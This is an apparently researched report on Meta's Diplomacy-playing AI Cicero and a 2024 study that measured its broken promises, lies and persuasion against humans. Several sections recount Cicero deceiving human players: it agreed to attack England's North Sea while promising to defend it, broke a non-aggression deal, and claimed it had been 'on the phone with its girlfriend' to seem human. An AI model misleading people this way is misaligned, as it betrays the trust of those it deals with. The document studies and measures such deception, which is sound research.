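# Cicero's victories, persuasion and deception in Diplomacy: the 2024 study by Wongkamjan and colleagues

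## Cicero and the dispute over its honesty, 2022 to May 2024

Cicero is an artificial intelligence program that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, form alliances and break them. Meta announced it in November 2022 as the first AI to reach human-level performance at the game. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, published in *Science* that December, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues presented the program and described its messages as largely honest. In 2023, outside researchers who had examined the game records released by Meta called Cicero an expert liar. Nobody had measured how often the program kept its word until Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues set out to test both claims in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024).

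### The game

Each player controls one of seven powers (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey) on a map of Europe before the First World War. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centers, and a player who holds 18 supply centers wins outright. Each winter, players with more centers than units may build armies or fleets, and those with fewer must disband the extra units. Most games end before anyone reaches 18 centers, either in an agreed draw or at a fixed date, and the score then depends on how many centers each player holds.

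Each turn, players first exchange private messages in pairs, about anything they like. Then they all submit their orders at the same time, one for each unit. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, and a fleet can carry an army over water. Support decides most fights, because one unit cannot dislodge another of equal strength but usually can with a second unit's support. The supporting unit may belong to a different power. Meta's researchers set out these rules in the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) and add that players often cannot make progress alone and so have to negotiate.

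Nothing players say to each other is binding. A player can promise support and then order an attack, and the victim finds out only when all the orders are revealed together. Bakhtin and colleagues give the example of France and England locked in a fight that both would gain from ending. Each would like to withdraw its units if the other does too, but neither can check before the orders are in. Even alliances that last many turns are temporary because, as Wongkamjan and colleagues point out, the aim of the game is to win alone.

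### How Cicero turns a plan into a message

Cicero consists of a planner, which works out moves, and a language model, which writes messages. The intent, which connects them, is the set of moves planned at a given moment for both Cicero and the player it is about to write to.

The planner starts by predicting what every player will do, given the board and the conversations so far. Its first guess comes from a model that imitates human players, and imitation alone would make it easy to dupe. The company's announcement, Meta's *CICERO* (2022), has an example. A player could write that he is glad Cicero has agreed to move its unit out of Paris. In the human games, sentences like that mostly follow a real agreement, so a pure imitator might leave Paris even where leaving is a blunder. The planner therefore corrects the first guess by assuming that each player tries to maximise

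*U = u − λD*

Here *u* is the player's expected value from a choice of moves, *D* measures how far that choice differs from what the imitation model predicts, and λ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. A large λ keeps the forecast close to typical human play, while a small one shifts it toward players following their own interest.

Cicero then chooses the moves with the highest expected value against that forecast, after adding a bonus for moves that a human who had held the same conversations would be likely to make. Cicero's earlier promises affect its orders through this bonus, which is the logarithm of the move's probability multiplied by a small weight, 0.003. Suppose that, after what Cicero has told its neighbours, a human would be fifty times less likely to attack than to hold. The attack then loses about 0.012 in the comparison. If the value is read as a share of the final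 score, an expected gain of just over one percentage point is enough to outweigh the promise. Bakhtin and colleagues deliberately kept the weight low so that Cicero could depart from the typical human move when that move was a poor one.

For the recipient's half of the intent, the planner picks the move that helps Cicero most from those the recipient seems reasonably likely to make. Cicero's messages therefore tend to propose moves that the other player might accept and that also serve Cicero.

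The language model has 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. Meta's researchers trained it on text from the internet and then on about 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games on the website webDiplomacy.net. It receives the state of the board, the past messages and the intent, and writes a message to match. If the intent is for Cicero to move into Bulgaria with its neighbour's help, the model might write a request for support into Bulgaria.

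Sixteen classifiers then check the draft for nonsense. A correspondence filter rejects messages that do not fit the intent; on 1,013 expert-labeled messages, it caught 65% of those that did not fit. A value filter estimates how each draft would change the other players' behaviour and rejects those that would make Cicero's planned moves less valuable.

The planner recomputes the intent every time Cicero sends or receives a message, and Cicero plays the latest version when the turn ends. So a message can match the intent that produced it and be false a minute later. Much of the dispute over Cicero's honesty is about whether this counts as dishonesty.

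### The "truthful" subset

To learn to write from an intent, the language model needed human messages labeled with the intent behind each one. The game records contain only the final orders, which are a poor guide to intent when the player was lying or changed plans after writing.

To deal with this, Meta's researchers trained a separate intent model to infer the moves under discussion from a conversation. They trained it only on turns in which the players' words seemed to agree with their orders, which they called the "truthful" subset. No human had marked the lies, so the researchers used an early version of the language model to estimate, for each turn, the probability that someone would open the next turn with an accusation such as "you lied to me last turn". They removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. To handle changes of plan, they cut each conversation off at the message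 in question and added an invented exchange in which both sides confirmed that they had entered the orders. On a small hand-labeled test set, the inferred moves matched the content of the message 97% of the time, against 77% for a simpler method.

If a human player wrote that he would stay out of Belgium and then attacked it, the procedure was meant to label his message with the plan he had stated. This would teach the language model to associate peaceful messages with peaceful plans. The lie stayed in the training data, because the truthful subset trained the intent model, while the language model still learned from nearly all of the 12.9 million messages.

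### The league of 2022

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online "blitz" league, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Games stopped at the end of the game year 1908, and each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of the number of supply centers they held. Cicero averaged 25.8%, more than twice the 12.4% average of its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played five or more.

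The opponents did not know they were playing against a program until the team told them afterwards. The website carried a general notice about AI research, but the team did not disclose Cicero's presence in these games because it expected players to try to identify Cicero and treat it differently. In an earlier experiment without dialogue, some players had tried to find the AI so they could attack it.

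Wongkamjan and colleagues object that these measures of winning don't show whether Cicero succeeded because of its conversation or its strategy. The objection seems right, since a strong enough tactician might double the average score with very ordinary messages. Meta also wrote that people often preferred working with Cicero over the other humans, but its announcement gives no figure for this.

The *Science* article reports a separate test of the messages. Two expert players, both among its authors, rated messages for 126 situations they had selected as interesting. They judged 93% of Cicero's messages, before filtering, to be consistent with its plan for the next moves. That is decent evidence that the language model wrote what the planner intended, but it doesn't show whether Cicero kept the same plan until the end of the turn.

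### "Largely honest and helpful"

The dispute began with a sentence near the end of the article by Bakhtin and colleagues. They wrote that although dishonesty is commonplace in Diplomacy, they had reached human-level performance by controlling the dialogue so that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

Several parts of Cicero's design were meant to keep it honest. The designers could have given the language model a decoy plan, but they chose to base its messages about the current turn on the moves Cicero intends to play. The planner chooses a single action for Cicero specifically to keep its messages consistent with its moves, and the correspondence filter removes some messages that don't match the plan. The researchers said that writing from the real plan maximises honesty but risks telling a player which of his territories Cicero is about to attack. They used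 the value filter to withhold messages that could leak such plans, so Cicero could keep quiet about an invasion and still be honest in the designers' sense.

Andrew Goff, a leading Diplomacy player who worked on the project, said in Vice's *Meta’s Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that Cicero played better when it was honest, even if that meant announcing its attacks outright. He reasoned that a player who hears the truth about an attack will also believe a promise of peace. He also said that the language model had to overcome the frequent lying by humans in its training data. Meta made the same case for honesty on its project page, under the heading "Using honesty as a tactic".

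Other public statements went further than the article. Mike Lewis, another member of the team, wrote that Cicero was designed to "never intentionally backstab", since its messages correspond to its current plans. The LessWrong post *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes him and a promotional video that presented Cicero as "fundamentally honest and fundamentally collaborative". However, according to the article, Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans.

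In a question-and-answer session on Reddit in December 2022, the team's account, MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero does not always follow through on what it has discussed, because it may change its mind, but that it "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Goff added that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident, when it meant its messages as it sent them but changed its plan later. By this standard, a message is honest if it matches Cicero's plan when it is sent, even if Cicero soon drops the plan without telling its partner.

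### The case against

Peter Park, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, later told Courthouse News that he had found the sentence in *Science* "suspiciously rosy and overconfident". He reasoned that well-timed betrayal is an advantage in Diplomacy, so a program that played so well was unlikely to be so well behaved. He and several colleagues began to search the game records. The results appeared in August 2023 in a preprint, *AI Deception*, by Park, Goldstein, Aidan O'Gara, Michael Chen and Dan Hendrycks. By then the project had grown into a survey of deception across many AI systems, with Cicero as its first example. The journal *Patterns* published a version on 10 May 2024.

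They define deception differently from the Cicero team, as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A system does not literally need beliefs or goals to meet this definition, only a regular pattern of behaviour that misleads people. By this definition, a program that makes promises, drops them without telling the other player and benefits is deceptive even if its promises were sincere when it sent them.

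Park and colleagues call their first case premeditated deception. In game 438141, Cicero played France against human opponents. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then assured England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. They argue that a change of mind cannot explain this, because Cicero planned the betrayal with Germany before making its arrangement with England.

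The order of events is awkward for Meta's account, and so is Cicero's design. The language model receives Cicero's messages with all six other players, so the agreement with Germany was among its inputs when it wrote to England. The value filter also screens messages by their effect on what other players do. Still, "premeditated" may be too strong. The planner recomputed the intent between messages and could have switched from one plan to the other and back. An intent also consists of moves, and a general assurance of protection is not a move, so the language model may have supplied it simply because human players write such things. Bakhtin and colleagues state that Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions and did not model its long-term effect on relationships. England was misled under either reading, but choosing between them would require the intent behind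 each message, and the published case includes only the messages.

Two further cases concern broken deals. In the same game, Cicero agreed with England on a demilitarized zone, an area that both would keep free of units, then quickly proposed to Germany that they attack England. It finished that game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked the human playing Russia despite their non-aggression agreement. When he asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected him to take his gains in Turkey and then betray it. This may well be what the team meant by a changed plan, as fear of a neighbour is an ordinary reason to strike first, but the agreement still failed to protect Russia. MetaAI_Official had said in the Reddit session that Cicero always tries to maximise its own score. Since Cicero also gave past conversation little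 weight when choosing moves, it would be expected to break deals whenever doing so looked likely to raise its score.

The last and best-known case followed a ten-minute server outage. When Cicero came back, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have helped Cicero's position by making it seem human. The statement was false when Cicero made it, so a later change of plan cannot excuse it. It also shows little about Cicero's strategy, because the planner dealt only with moves on the board and could not have specified a message about a girlfriend. The more likely source is the language model, which had learned from millions of messages by people who could truthfully give such an excuse.

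Park and colleagues searched the transcripts for deception and reported the cases they found. Two of the four episodes come from a single game. The Austrian episode comes from a tweet by Haydn Belfield, and the girlfriend episode from one by Emily Dinan, a member of the Cicero team, who had posted it as a joke. Park and colleagues' account of Cicero includes no count of promises made and broken, and no comparison with the humans at the same table. Even so, they used sweeping language, writing that Cicero "turned out to be an expert liar" and that Meta had led the editors and reviewers of *Science* to publish a "falsehood". Park said in a press statement, carried in Live Science's *'Master of deception'*, that Cicero had become a master of deception and that Meta had "failed to train its AI to win honestly".

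In a statement to the news agency AFP, which the Taipei Times (2024) printed in May 2024, Meta neither defended the sentence nor contested the claim about Cicero's deceptions. It said that Cicero was "purely a research project", that the models were trained solely to play Diplomacy, and that it had no plans to use the research in its products. This addressed only worries about future uses of the technology. Four episodes are enough to refute the claim that Cicero is fundamentally honest, but they are much weaker evidence against "largely honest", which is a claim about frequency. Cicero sent 5,277 messages in the league alone, and neither Meta nor its critics had worked out what share of its promises it kept.

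## How the 2024 study measured broken promises, lies and persuasion

Deception is hard to count because it changes what somebody believes. To show that Germany deceived England in a game of Diplomacy, a researcher would have to know what England believed before and after Germany's message. The game records don't contain those beliefs, but they do contain every message and order. Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore left deception in the broad sense to future work and looked for narrower behaviors that they could identify by comparing messages with orders.

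The researchers counted a commitment as broken when a player said they would make a move but left it out of their final orders. They counted persuasion as successful when the recipient of a message made a suggested move that they had not planned before the talks. They also asked the human players to mark lies, since a lie need not involve a promised move. This still misses some deception, because some top players deceive on purpose without writing anything untrue.

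### The games

The researchers ran 24 games, each with two to four humans and Cicero in the other seats. In total, humans filled 69 seats and Cicero 99. The human players came from Diplomacy forums, including ones on Discord and Reddit, and earned at least $70 for a game of about three hours. A game typically ended after fourteen movement turns. Each of these turns lasted ten minutes, which gave players twice as long to negotiate as in Meta's league.

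Unlike Meta's league opponents, the players in these games knew beforehand that a bot would be playing, and they guessed which other powers were human. This may have changed how they treated Cicero.

The games produced 27,665 messages, of which Cicero wrote 20,270. Cicero averaged about 205 messages per seat, compared with 107 for the humans, so a fair comparison has to use rates per message rather than totals. Humans also played France 14 times but England only five, and some powers are easier to play than others.

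### From messages to moves

Orders have a fixed form, such as "the fleet in Skagerrak moves to Sweden", but players write to each other however they like. Before a program can check a message against the orders, it has to work out which moves the message is about. The researchers did this with abstract meaning representation (AMR), a machine-readable notation for who does what to whom in a sentence. *Abstract meaning representation for sembanking* (Banarescu, Bonial and colleagues, 2013) presented AMR as a language for writing down the meanings of thousands of English sentences.

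Suppose Austria writes to Italy, "I'm moving to Brest". The AMR for this sentence starts from the concept "move" and has two branches, one for the thing that moves, a unit belonging to Austria, and one for the destination, the province of Brest. Austria calls itself only "I" in the sentence, so the annotator takes "Austria" from the sender's name. The AMR has no starting province for the unit because Austria didn't mention one, though a player looking at the map would normally fill it in.

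Most utterances about moves had gaps like this. The annotators labelled 8,878 utterances, ranging from one word to several sentences, and could see the sender, the recipient, the season and, where there was one, the map. They gave 4,412 utterances, such as "Lemme think about your idea", an empty AMR because they had no move content. Only 598 contained full information. Another 3,306 left out something such as the unit's type, location or nationality, and in the other 562 the player agreed to something without stating what it was.

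Programs that play Diplomacy already had a formal language, DAIDE, but it requires every element of a statement to be in a fixed position, so it works poorly when elements are missing. The researchers kept its basic concepts, such as "ally" and "move", and added others that matter in negotiation, including "betray", "threaten" and "warn".

They then trained a parser to produce AMRs for new messages and scored it with SMATCH, which measures how much its output overlaps with a human annotator's. ISI's *Evaluation Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR)* defines SMATCH as an F-score over the semantic triples in two AMRs. A triple is a single labeled link, for example that the move's destination is Brest. The F-score combines the share of the parser's triples that are right with the share of the annotator's triples that the parser finds, and a perfect match scores 100.

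A parser trained on general English scored 22.8. Training on the annotated Diplomacy messages raised the score to 61.9. Adding the names of the sender and recipient raised it to 64.6, and encoding those names separately from the text raised it to 65.4. The researchers then replaced pronouns with country names, and abbreviations with full province names, which brought the score to 66.6. The parser still makes many errors, and both of the automatic measures depend on it.

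### The two formulas

For a broken commitment, let *p* be a move that player *i* promises to make and *Fᵢ* the set of orders that *i* finally submits. Then

*BC = 1 if p ∉ Fᵢ, and 0 otherwise*

The symbol ∉ means "is not in". The measure equals 1, meaning a broken commitment, when the player's final orders don't include the promised move. Agreeing to another player's proposal also counts as promising the move.

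For persuasion, let *s* be a move that player *i* suggests to player *j*, *Iⱼ* the moves that *j* intended before the talks and *Fⱼ* the orders that *j* finally submits. Then

*Per = 1 if s ∈ Fⱼ and s ∉ Iⱼ, and 0 otherwise*

The suggestion has to appear in the recipient's final orders and must not have been part of the original plan.

Wongkamjan and colleagues illustrate both with one exchange. Germany has a fleet in Skagerrak and plans to move it to the North Sea. England, with a fleet in Norway, tells Germany that it could take St. Petersburg from Russia if it first gets into Sweden, and offers to support the move. Germany agrees and says it is moving to Sweden.

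If Germany's fleet then goes to Sweden, Germany has kept its word, so *BC* is 0. England has persuaded Germany, because the move to Sweden is in Germany's final orders but was not in its plan, so *Per* is 1. If the fleet attacks Norway instead, *BC* is 1. *Per* is 0, because Germany has changed its plan but not to the move that England suggested. If Germany had been planning to go to Sweden all along, going there would count as neither a broken commitment nor persuasion.

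The persuasion formula needs a record of what each player planned before anyone spoke. Humans entered their planned moves before each round of negotiation. For Cicero, the researchers logged the intent behind its messages. Cicero's intent changes during the talks, so the two records are comparable only if the logged intent dates from before the talks began.

The formula for broken commitments doesn't take motive into account. In an example from Wongkamjan and colleagues, Germany agrees to go to Sweden, then sends its fleet to Denmark to defend against France and doesn't tell England. They count this as deception even if Germany meant no harm, because England may have supported a move that Germany never made. The Cicero team's defence is that the program was sincere when it wrote its messages and changed its plan later, but this makes no difference under the formula. The formula is also strict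 in having no term for a promise that a player openly withdraws before the turn ends, although a partner who has been warned is hardly deceived.

The persuasion formula cannot distinguish influence from coincidence. Germany might move to Sweden because Russia's behaviour alarmed it, and England would still be credited with persuading it. The formula also does not count talking a player out of doubts about a move they had already planned. This could lower Cicero's score in particular, since recipients will already be planning some of the moves it proposes as likely to be accepted.

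### How accurate the detectors are

To check the broken-commitment detector, the researchers compared its output with human experts' judgments on 4,792 messages from both humans and Cicero. The experts considered 28 of the messages lies. The detector caught 20 of these, missed 8 and raised 19 false alarms. Its precision (the share of its alarms that were right) was 20 out of 39, or 0.51, and its recall (the share of the lies that it caught) was 20 out of 28, or 0.71.

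| | Detector: broken commitment | Detector: none |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: lie | 20 | 8 |
| Experts: not a lie | 19 | 4,745 |

The detector was right about more than 99% of the messages, but a detector that never flagged anything would have been too, because the experts saw a lie in only about one message in 170. Precision and recall are more informative, but they rest on few cases, so a standard 95% interval for the precision is wide, from roughly 0.36 to 0.66. The detector also flagged about 40% more messages than the experts did in this sample, so the raw rates of broken commitments are probably somewhat too high.

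A comparison between humans and Cicero could still be valid if the parser misread both equally often. But the published check pools all senders, so it doesn't show whether the error rates differ.

The persuasion detector did better, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72. This may be because the formulas turn parser errors into different kinds of mistakes. If the parser misreads a promise as a move nobody mentioned, the sender's orders will almost certainly not include that move, and the commitment detector will wrongly report a broken commitment. If it misreads a suggestion in the same way, the recipient's orders are unlikely to include the invented move, so the error usually causes a missed case rather than a false alarm.

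Several of the false alarms come from the parser. In one example, Turkey offers Italy a deal if Italy retreats from Serbia to Budapest, and Italy answers that it will do so if its unit is forced out of Serbia. The parser turned this conditional promise into a plan to move to Serbia, which was not a valid move. When Italy did not make that move, the detector recorded a broken commitment. Short replies such as "Sure" cause similar errors because the parser sometimes attaches a made-up move to them.

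The detector's misses are mostly due to the definition. In one game Cicero, playing Turkey, proposed an alliance to the human playing Italy. Italy accepted warmly, on condition that Turkey did not build too many fleets, but was deceiving Cicero. The reply named no move, so the detector had nothing to check against Italy's orders. Wongkamjan and colleagues also considered extracting relationships between players, but decided that this would first need new data from human players.

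The detector also works poorly on long conversations, because it looks back only as far as the previous message. In one exchange, France and Germany discussed Norway, Belgium and Spain and agreed along the way to keep units out of their border area, which includes the Ruhr. Germany meant to move into the Ruhr that same turn, but the detector cannot follow an agreement through a dozen messages as a human reader can.

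Later work by some of the same researchers suggests that a measure based on moves misses many lies. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted 842 lies that players had marked in an earlier set of twelve games among humans. Only 286, about a third, were about moves. The others included feigned loyalty, false excuses and withheld information.

The same paper presents a different detector, which uses the wording of a message and Cicero's estimates of what each player stands to gain to spot lies. It missed 61 of the 80 lies in its test set, and the parser had found no move in 41 of those. When the researchers corrected the parses of the other 20 by hand, recall rose only from 0.238 to 0.300. Better parsing would presumably help the 2024 detector too, especially by reducing false alarms, but it would not enable the detector to catch lies about friendship or trust.

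### Lies marked by the players

In the 2024 games, humans labeled every message they sent as truth, lie or neutral, and every message they received as truth or lie. A deliberate lie is a message that its human sender marked as a lie when sending it, and a perceived lie is one that its human recipient marked as a lie. The researchers started from a definition used in earlier Diplomacy research, that liars say what they know to be false in an attempt to deceive the listener. They let players also use the label for hedging about the state of an alliance and for anything else they felt was deceptive.

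Cicero makes no such marks. Humans could accuse it of lying, but the study has no count of Cicero's deliberate lies to compare with theirs. Only the two automatic measures apply to both Cicero and the humans.

The marks also agree poorly with labels from outside experts, who reviewed messages from four of the games. Of 1,611 messages sent by humans, the senders had marked 75 as lies. The experts confirmed only 3 of those and found 13 other lies that the senders had not marked.

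Wongkamjan and colleagues take this as a sign that human lie marks are not always correct. That seems unfair to the senders, at least for the 72 lies that the experts did not recognize. A player knows whether they meant what they wrote, while an expert sees only the messages and moves, and feigned friendship may leave no trace in either. The result reflects the limits of the experts' labels at least as much as mistakes by the senders. Those labels are also the standard for the broken-commitment detector, so its recall of 0.71 covers only lies that an outsider can recognize, and its recall for all lies must be much lower.

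The unmarked lies are easier to explain. In one case, Germany asked France to keep Burgundy clear. France agreed, marked the message as true and then moved into Burgundy. In another, England wrote that it was holding London, also marked this as true, and sent its London army to Edinburgh. According to the researchers, players are sometimes honest when they write and decide later to break their word. The Cicero team had said the same of its program.

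Recipients did no better by the experts' standard. Humans perceived 289 of the 1,868 messages they received as lies, and the experts agreed that 5 of those were lies. The experts found another 7 lies that the recipients had believed.

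## What the games showed about winning, lying and persuading

Cicero's success in Meta's league could have come from its messages, its moves or both. To separate the two, Wongkamjan and colleagues had Cicero play 180 games against copies of itself and varied what the copies could say to each other. They also compared how often Cicero and the humans won, broke promises and changed another player's plans in their 24 games together.

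### Cicero against itself

In each of the 180 games, the researchers picked three of the seven copies at random to send messages, while the other four played in silence. Within a game, all three used the same kind of communication, and each kind was used in 60 games. With full language, they wrote freely, as Cicero does with humans. With move content only, a message was delivered only if the AMR parser found game actions in it. With random messages, the copies sent lines from old Diplomacy games, matched by sender, recipient and year but unlikely to fit the board position.

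The games stopped after 14 movement turns. A linear regression estimated how each power and each kind of communication affected the number of supply centers. Playing France rather than Russia, the median power, added 2.8 centers (95% interval 2.0 to 3.6). Move content, the best kind of communication, added 0.2 centers over random messages (interval -0.5 to 0.9). No kind of communication differed significantly from random messages, so copies of Cicero that could negotiate in full English did no measurably better than copies that sent old messages from unrelated players.

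Wongkamjan and colleagues read this as support for their hypothesis that tactics drive Cicero's performance. The small effect of communication fits that view. The large effect of playing France is weaker support, because France's advantage comes from its place on the map. Every copy had the same planner, so the experiment never varied tactical skill. The researchers also calculate that the choice of power mattered 14 times as much as the best kind of communication, but that ratio is unreliable because the smaller effect could be zero or 0.9 of a center. A gain of 0.9 would be sizeable, since 34 centers among seven players average just under five each.

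The experiment also can't show how Cicero's messages affect games with humans. Copies of one program can predict each other's moves fairly well without talking, and Cicero gives conversation little weight when choosing its moves. A human may take a neighbour's silence or nonsense for hostility, or recognise the neighbour as a bot and attack it. Messages useless to another Cicero might still keep a human player friendly for a few turns.

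The researchers planned to test this with five to ten more games against humans, in which Cicero would send only move content, to see whether it still won as often. They do not appear to have reported any such games. Wongkamjan's 2025 doctoral proposal, *Enhancing Human-AI Interactions through Reinforcement Learning*, summarizes the work on Cicero without mentioning these games, and Wongkamjan's CV lists no paper about them.

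The group ran another dozen games with humans, this time using Cicero's full language and making it an adviser to the human players (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024, *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*). Each turn, they randomly assigned every human to see Cicero's suggested moves, its suggested messages, both or neither. Players who saw both gained the most supply centers, and players who saw only moves did slightly better than those who saw neither. Message suggestions alone were associated with worse results.

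This is closer to the missing experiment than self-play is, since it involved humans and random assignment. But experienced players accepted only 3.4% of the suggested messages and novices 6.3%, so the result provides little evidence about what happens when players send them. Cicero also played in these games and won eight of the twelve.

### Talk and success among humans

Among human players, negotiation does correlate with winning. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, studied 4,000 human games from webDiplomacy. They used a language model to label every message for eight tactics, including discussing moves, giving reasons, building rapport, apologising and sharing information about other players. All eight correlated with gains in supply centers over the game year. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation, at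 0.24, followed by building rapport, at 0.20. Eventual winners also used the tactics more often than losers, even when both held the same number of centers, and the difference was clearest at five and six centers.

A correlation of 0.24 corresponds to about 6% of the variation in gains, and the cause could run in either direction. A player about to take a center needs to arrange support for the attack, and so sends messages about moves. A player whose position is collapsing has less to offer and fewer people to write to. Skilled players may be good at both planning and negotiating, so their messages would correlate with success even if they had no effect.

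Li and colleagues tried to deal with some of this by comparing players with equal numbers of centers. That removes part of the advantage of being ahead, but two players with five centers each can still differ greatly in prospects and skill. They also adjusted for how much each player wrote, which was closely tied to the use of every tactic. After that adjustment, discussing moves and building rapport were still associated with gains, but reassurance and sharing information were now associated with losses. It would take an experiment to find out whether the talk itself helps. The self-play games were such an experiment, but they included no humans.

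### Twenty wins in 24 games

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games against humans, but it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. Per seat, Cicero won about one game in five and the humans about one in seventeen, compared with one in seven for equal players. If the players had been equal, Cicero would win 20 or more games in only about one in a hundred such series. The result is therefore good evidence that Cicero was the stronger player, though weaker evidence than the raw score suggests.

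The assignment of powers doesn't explain Cicero's advantage. Humans played France, the strongest power in the self-play games, more often than any other power. With each of the seven powers, Cicero finished with more supply centers on average than humans did.

| Power | Humans | Cicero | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
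| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 | 5.8 |

Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that humans keep up with Cicero when their power requires careful coordination, as Italy does with its mix of fleets and armies, and fall behind when it requires less, as Austria does with its short coastline. Turkey doesn't fit this explanation well, since it also needs both fleets and armies, but humans playing it did almost as poorly as those playing Austria. Each power's average comes from about ten human seats, and fewer for England, so a couple of early defeats could account for much of any one gap.

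### Spotting the bot

The researchers used an F-score, as they had for the parser, to measure how well players guessed which opponents were human. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rose from 0.58 at the end of the first movement turn to 0.81 by the end of the game. People playing against Cicero for the first time reached 0.77, and returning players did better. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know that such programs may be playing.

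The final F-score of about 0.8 is weak evidence that players could recognise Cicero, because Cicero filled about two-thirds of the seats facing each human. If the F-score measures success at finding Cicero, as the researchers' description suggests, a player who called every opponent a bot would have scored about the same. The rise during the game could mean that players learned to recognise Cicero, or that they became more willing to call everyone a bot.

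The players were not very confident that they could identify the AIs. In 42 survey responses on a five-point scale, 12 agreed that they could identify all of them and 14 disagreed. Their lies are better evidence that they could tell the difference, because they lied to Cicero much more often than to each other.

### Broken promises

The detector found broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to humans. The rate was 1.2% for humans writing to Cicero and 1.5% for humans writing to each other, about twice Cicero's. The table gives the counts behind these rates, along with the success rates for persuasion.

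| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate per message | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% | 7.0% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |

The counts are small, and experts who checked a sample of the detector's alarms found that about half were false. The difference between 1.2% and 1.5% could easily be chance. The gap between Cicero and the humans is harder to explain by chance alone, if the detector makes mistakes equally often with both.

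Counting broken commitments per message also gives a lower rate to whoever writes more. Cicero sent nearly twice as many messages per seat as the humans did, and many messages in Diplomacy contain no promise. Most of the difference disappears over a whole three-hour game, in which each Cicero broke about 1.3 commitments on average (130 over 99 seats) and each human about 1.4 (98 over 69 seats). The rate per message is more useful to a player deciding whether to believe the next message, and by that measure Cicero looks clearly more reliable.

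### Suspicion and deliberate lies

The humans nevertheless suspected Cicero more. They marked 14.4% of its messages to them as lies (1,005 of 6,960), compared with 7.1% of the messages from other humans (162 of 2,276). In the survey, 19 of the 42 responses agreed that the human players communicated transparently, while only seven said the same of the AI players.

Cicero's style may be part of the reason. Lee (2024), in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, quotes Jonathan May, one of the study's authors, who called what Cicero says over the course of a game "garbage" and "not reflective of what it's actually doing". A player could easily mistake an incoherent message for a dishonest one. But if Cicero's messages had so little to do with its moves, the detector should have found more broken commitments than it did, unless few of the messages named a move the detector could check. Players who knew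 a bot was in the game may also have been quicker to suspect any message that seemed to come from one.

Their suspicions were a poor guide to which messages were lies. In messages between humans, where senders marked their own lies, recipients correctly identified five of the 45 marked, or about one in nine. Someone who marked 7.1% of messages at random would have caught about three. Wongkamjan and colleagues report the five as 0.2% of all 2,276 messages, but the share of lies caught is a more useful measure.

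Humans marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as deliberate lies, and 45 of their messages to other humans. That is about 5.3% of the messages they sent to Cicero and 2.0% of those they sent to each other, a ratio of less than three to one. The researchers report 3.7% and 0.6% because they divide both counts by all 7,395 messages that humans sent. This raises the ratio to about six to one, because humans sent Cicero more than twice as many messages as they sent each other.

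Wongkamjan and colleagues say humans lie more to Cicero than to each other because they believe it doesn't hold grudges. But in the twelve earlier human-only games that Wongkamjan and colleagues used in *Should I Trust You?*, players marked 4.9% of their messages as lies. By that standard, the humans who played with Cicero lied to it at an ordinary rate and were unusually honest with each other. They may have sided with each other against the bots, but the two sets of games are too different for the comparison to show whether they did.

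Humans marked far more lies in their messages to Cicero than in those to other humans, but the detector found no higher rate of broken commitments to Cicero. The detector can only check statements about the sender's next move, so most of the extra lies were presumably about other things.

### Persuasion and cooperation

Cicero tried to persuade people as often as humans did. About 8% of messages from each contained a suggestion that counted as an attempt. But humans adopted 21.1% of the suggestions they received from other humans and only 10.9% of those from Cicero.

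The published percentages imply that humans tried to persuade other humans roughly 180 times and succeeded about 40 times, while Cicero tried to persuade humans roughly 560 times and succeeded about 60 times. The difference in success rates is unlikely to be due to chance. Each of Cicero's suggestions was only about half as likely to succeed, but it wrote so much that it changed more human moves in total than the humans did.

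The human advantage in persuasion almost disappeared when the recipient was Cicero. Humans succeeded 8.6% of the time, compared with 7.0% for other copies of Cicero. May told Lee that Cicero "doesn't significantly react to what other players are saying", which fits the design of its planner.

Cicero's weakness at persuasion therefore shows up only with humans, and these humans knew that bots were playing. They may have rejected its suggestions because the suggestions were poor or badly argued, or because the players thought a machine had made them. The study can't distinguish these explanations, but an experiment could by showing players the same suggestions under a human's name and under Cicero's. Cicero's messages may have worked better in Meta's league, where its opponents didn't know about it, but nobody measured persuasion in those games.

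The study's title also mentions "less cooperation", which the study did not measure separately. The closest evidence is from the survey. In 22 of the 42 responses, players disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, and in 12 they agreed. For making plans with "other players", 13 disagreed and 14 agreed. Some may have counted the bots among the "other players", in which case the answers understate how much easier they found it to plan with humans. Only six agreed that they enjoyed talking with the AIs, while 22 disagreed. Cooperation with Cicero was difficult for many players, but more than a quarter said they had managed to make plans with it.

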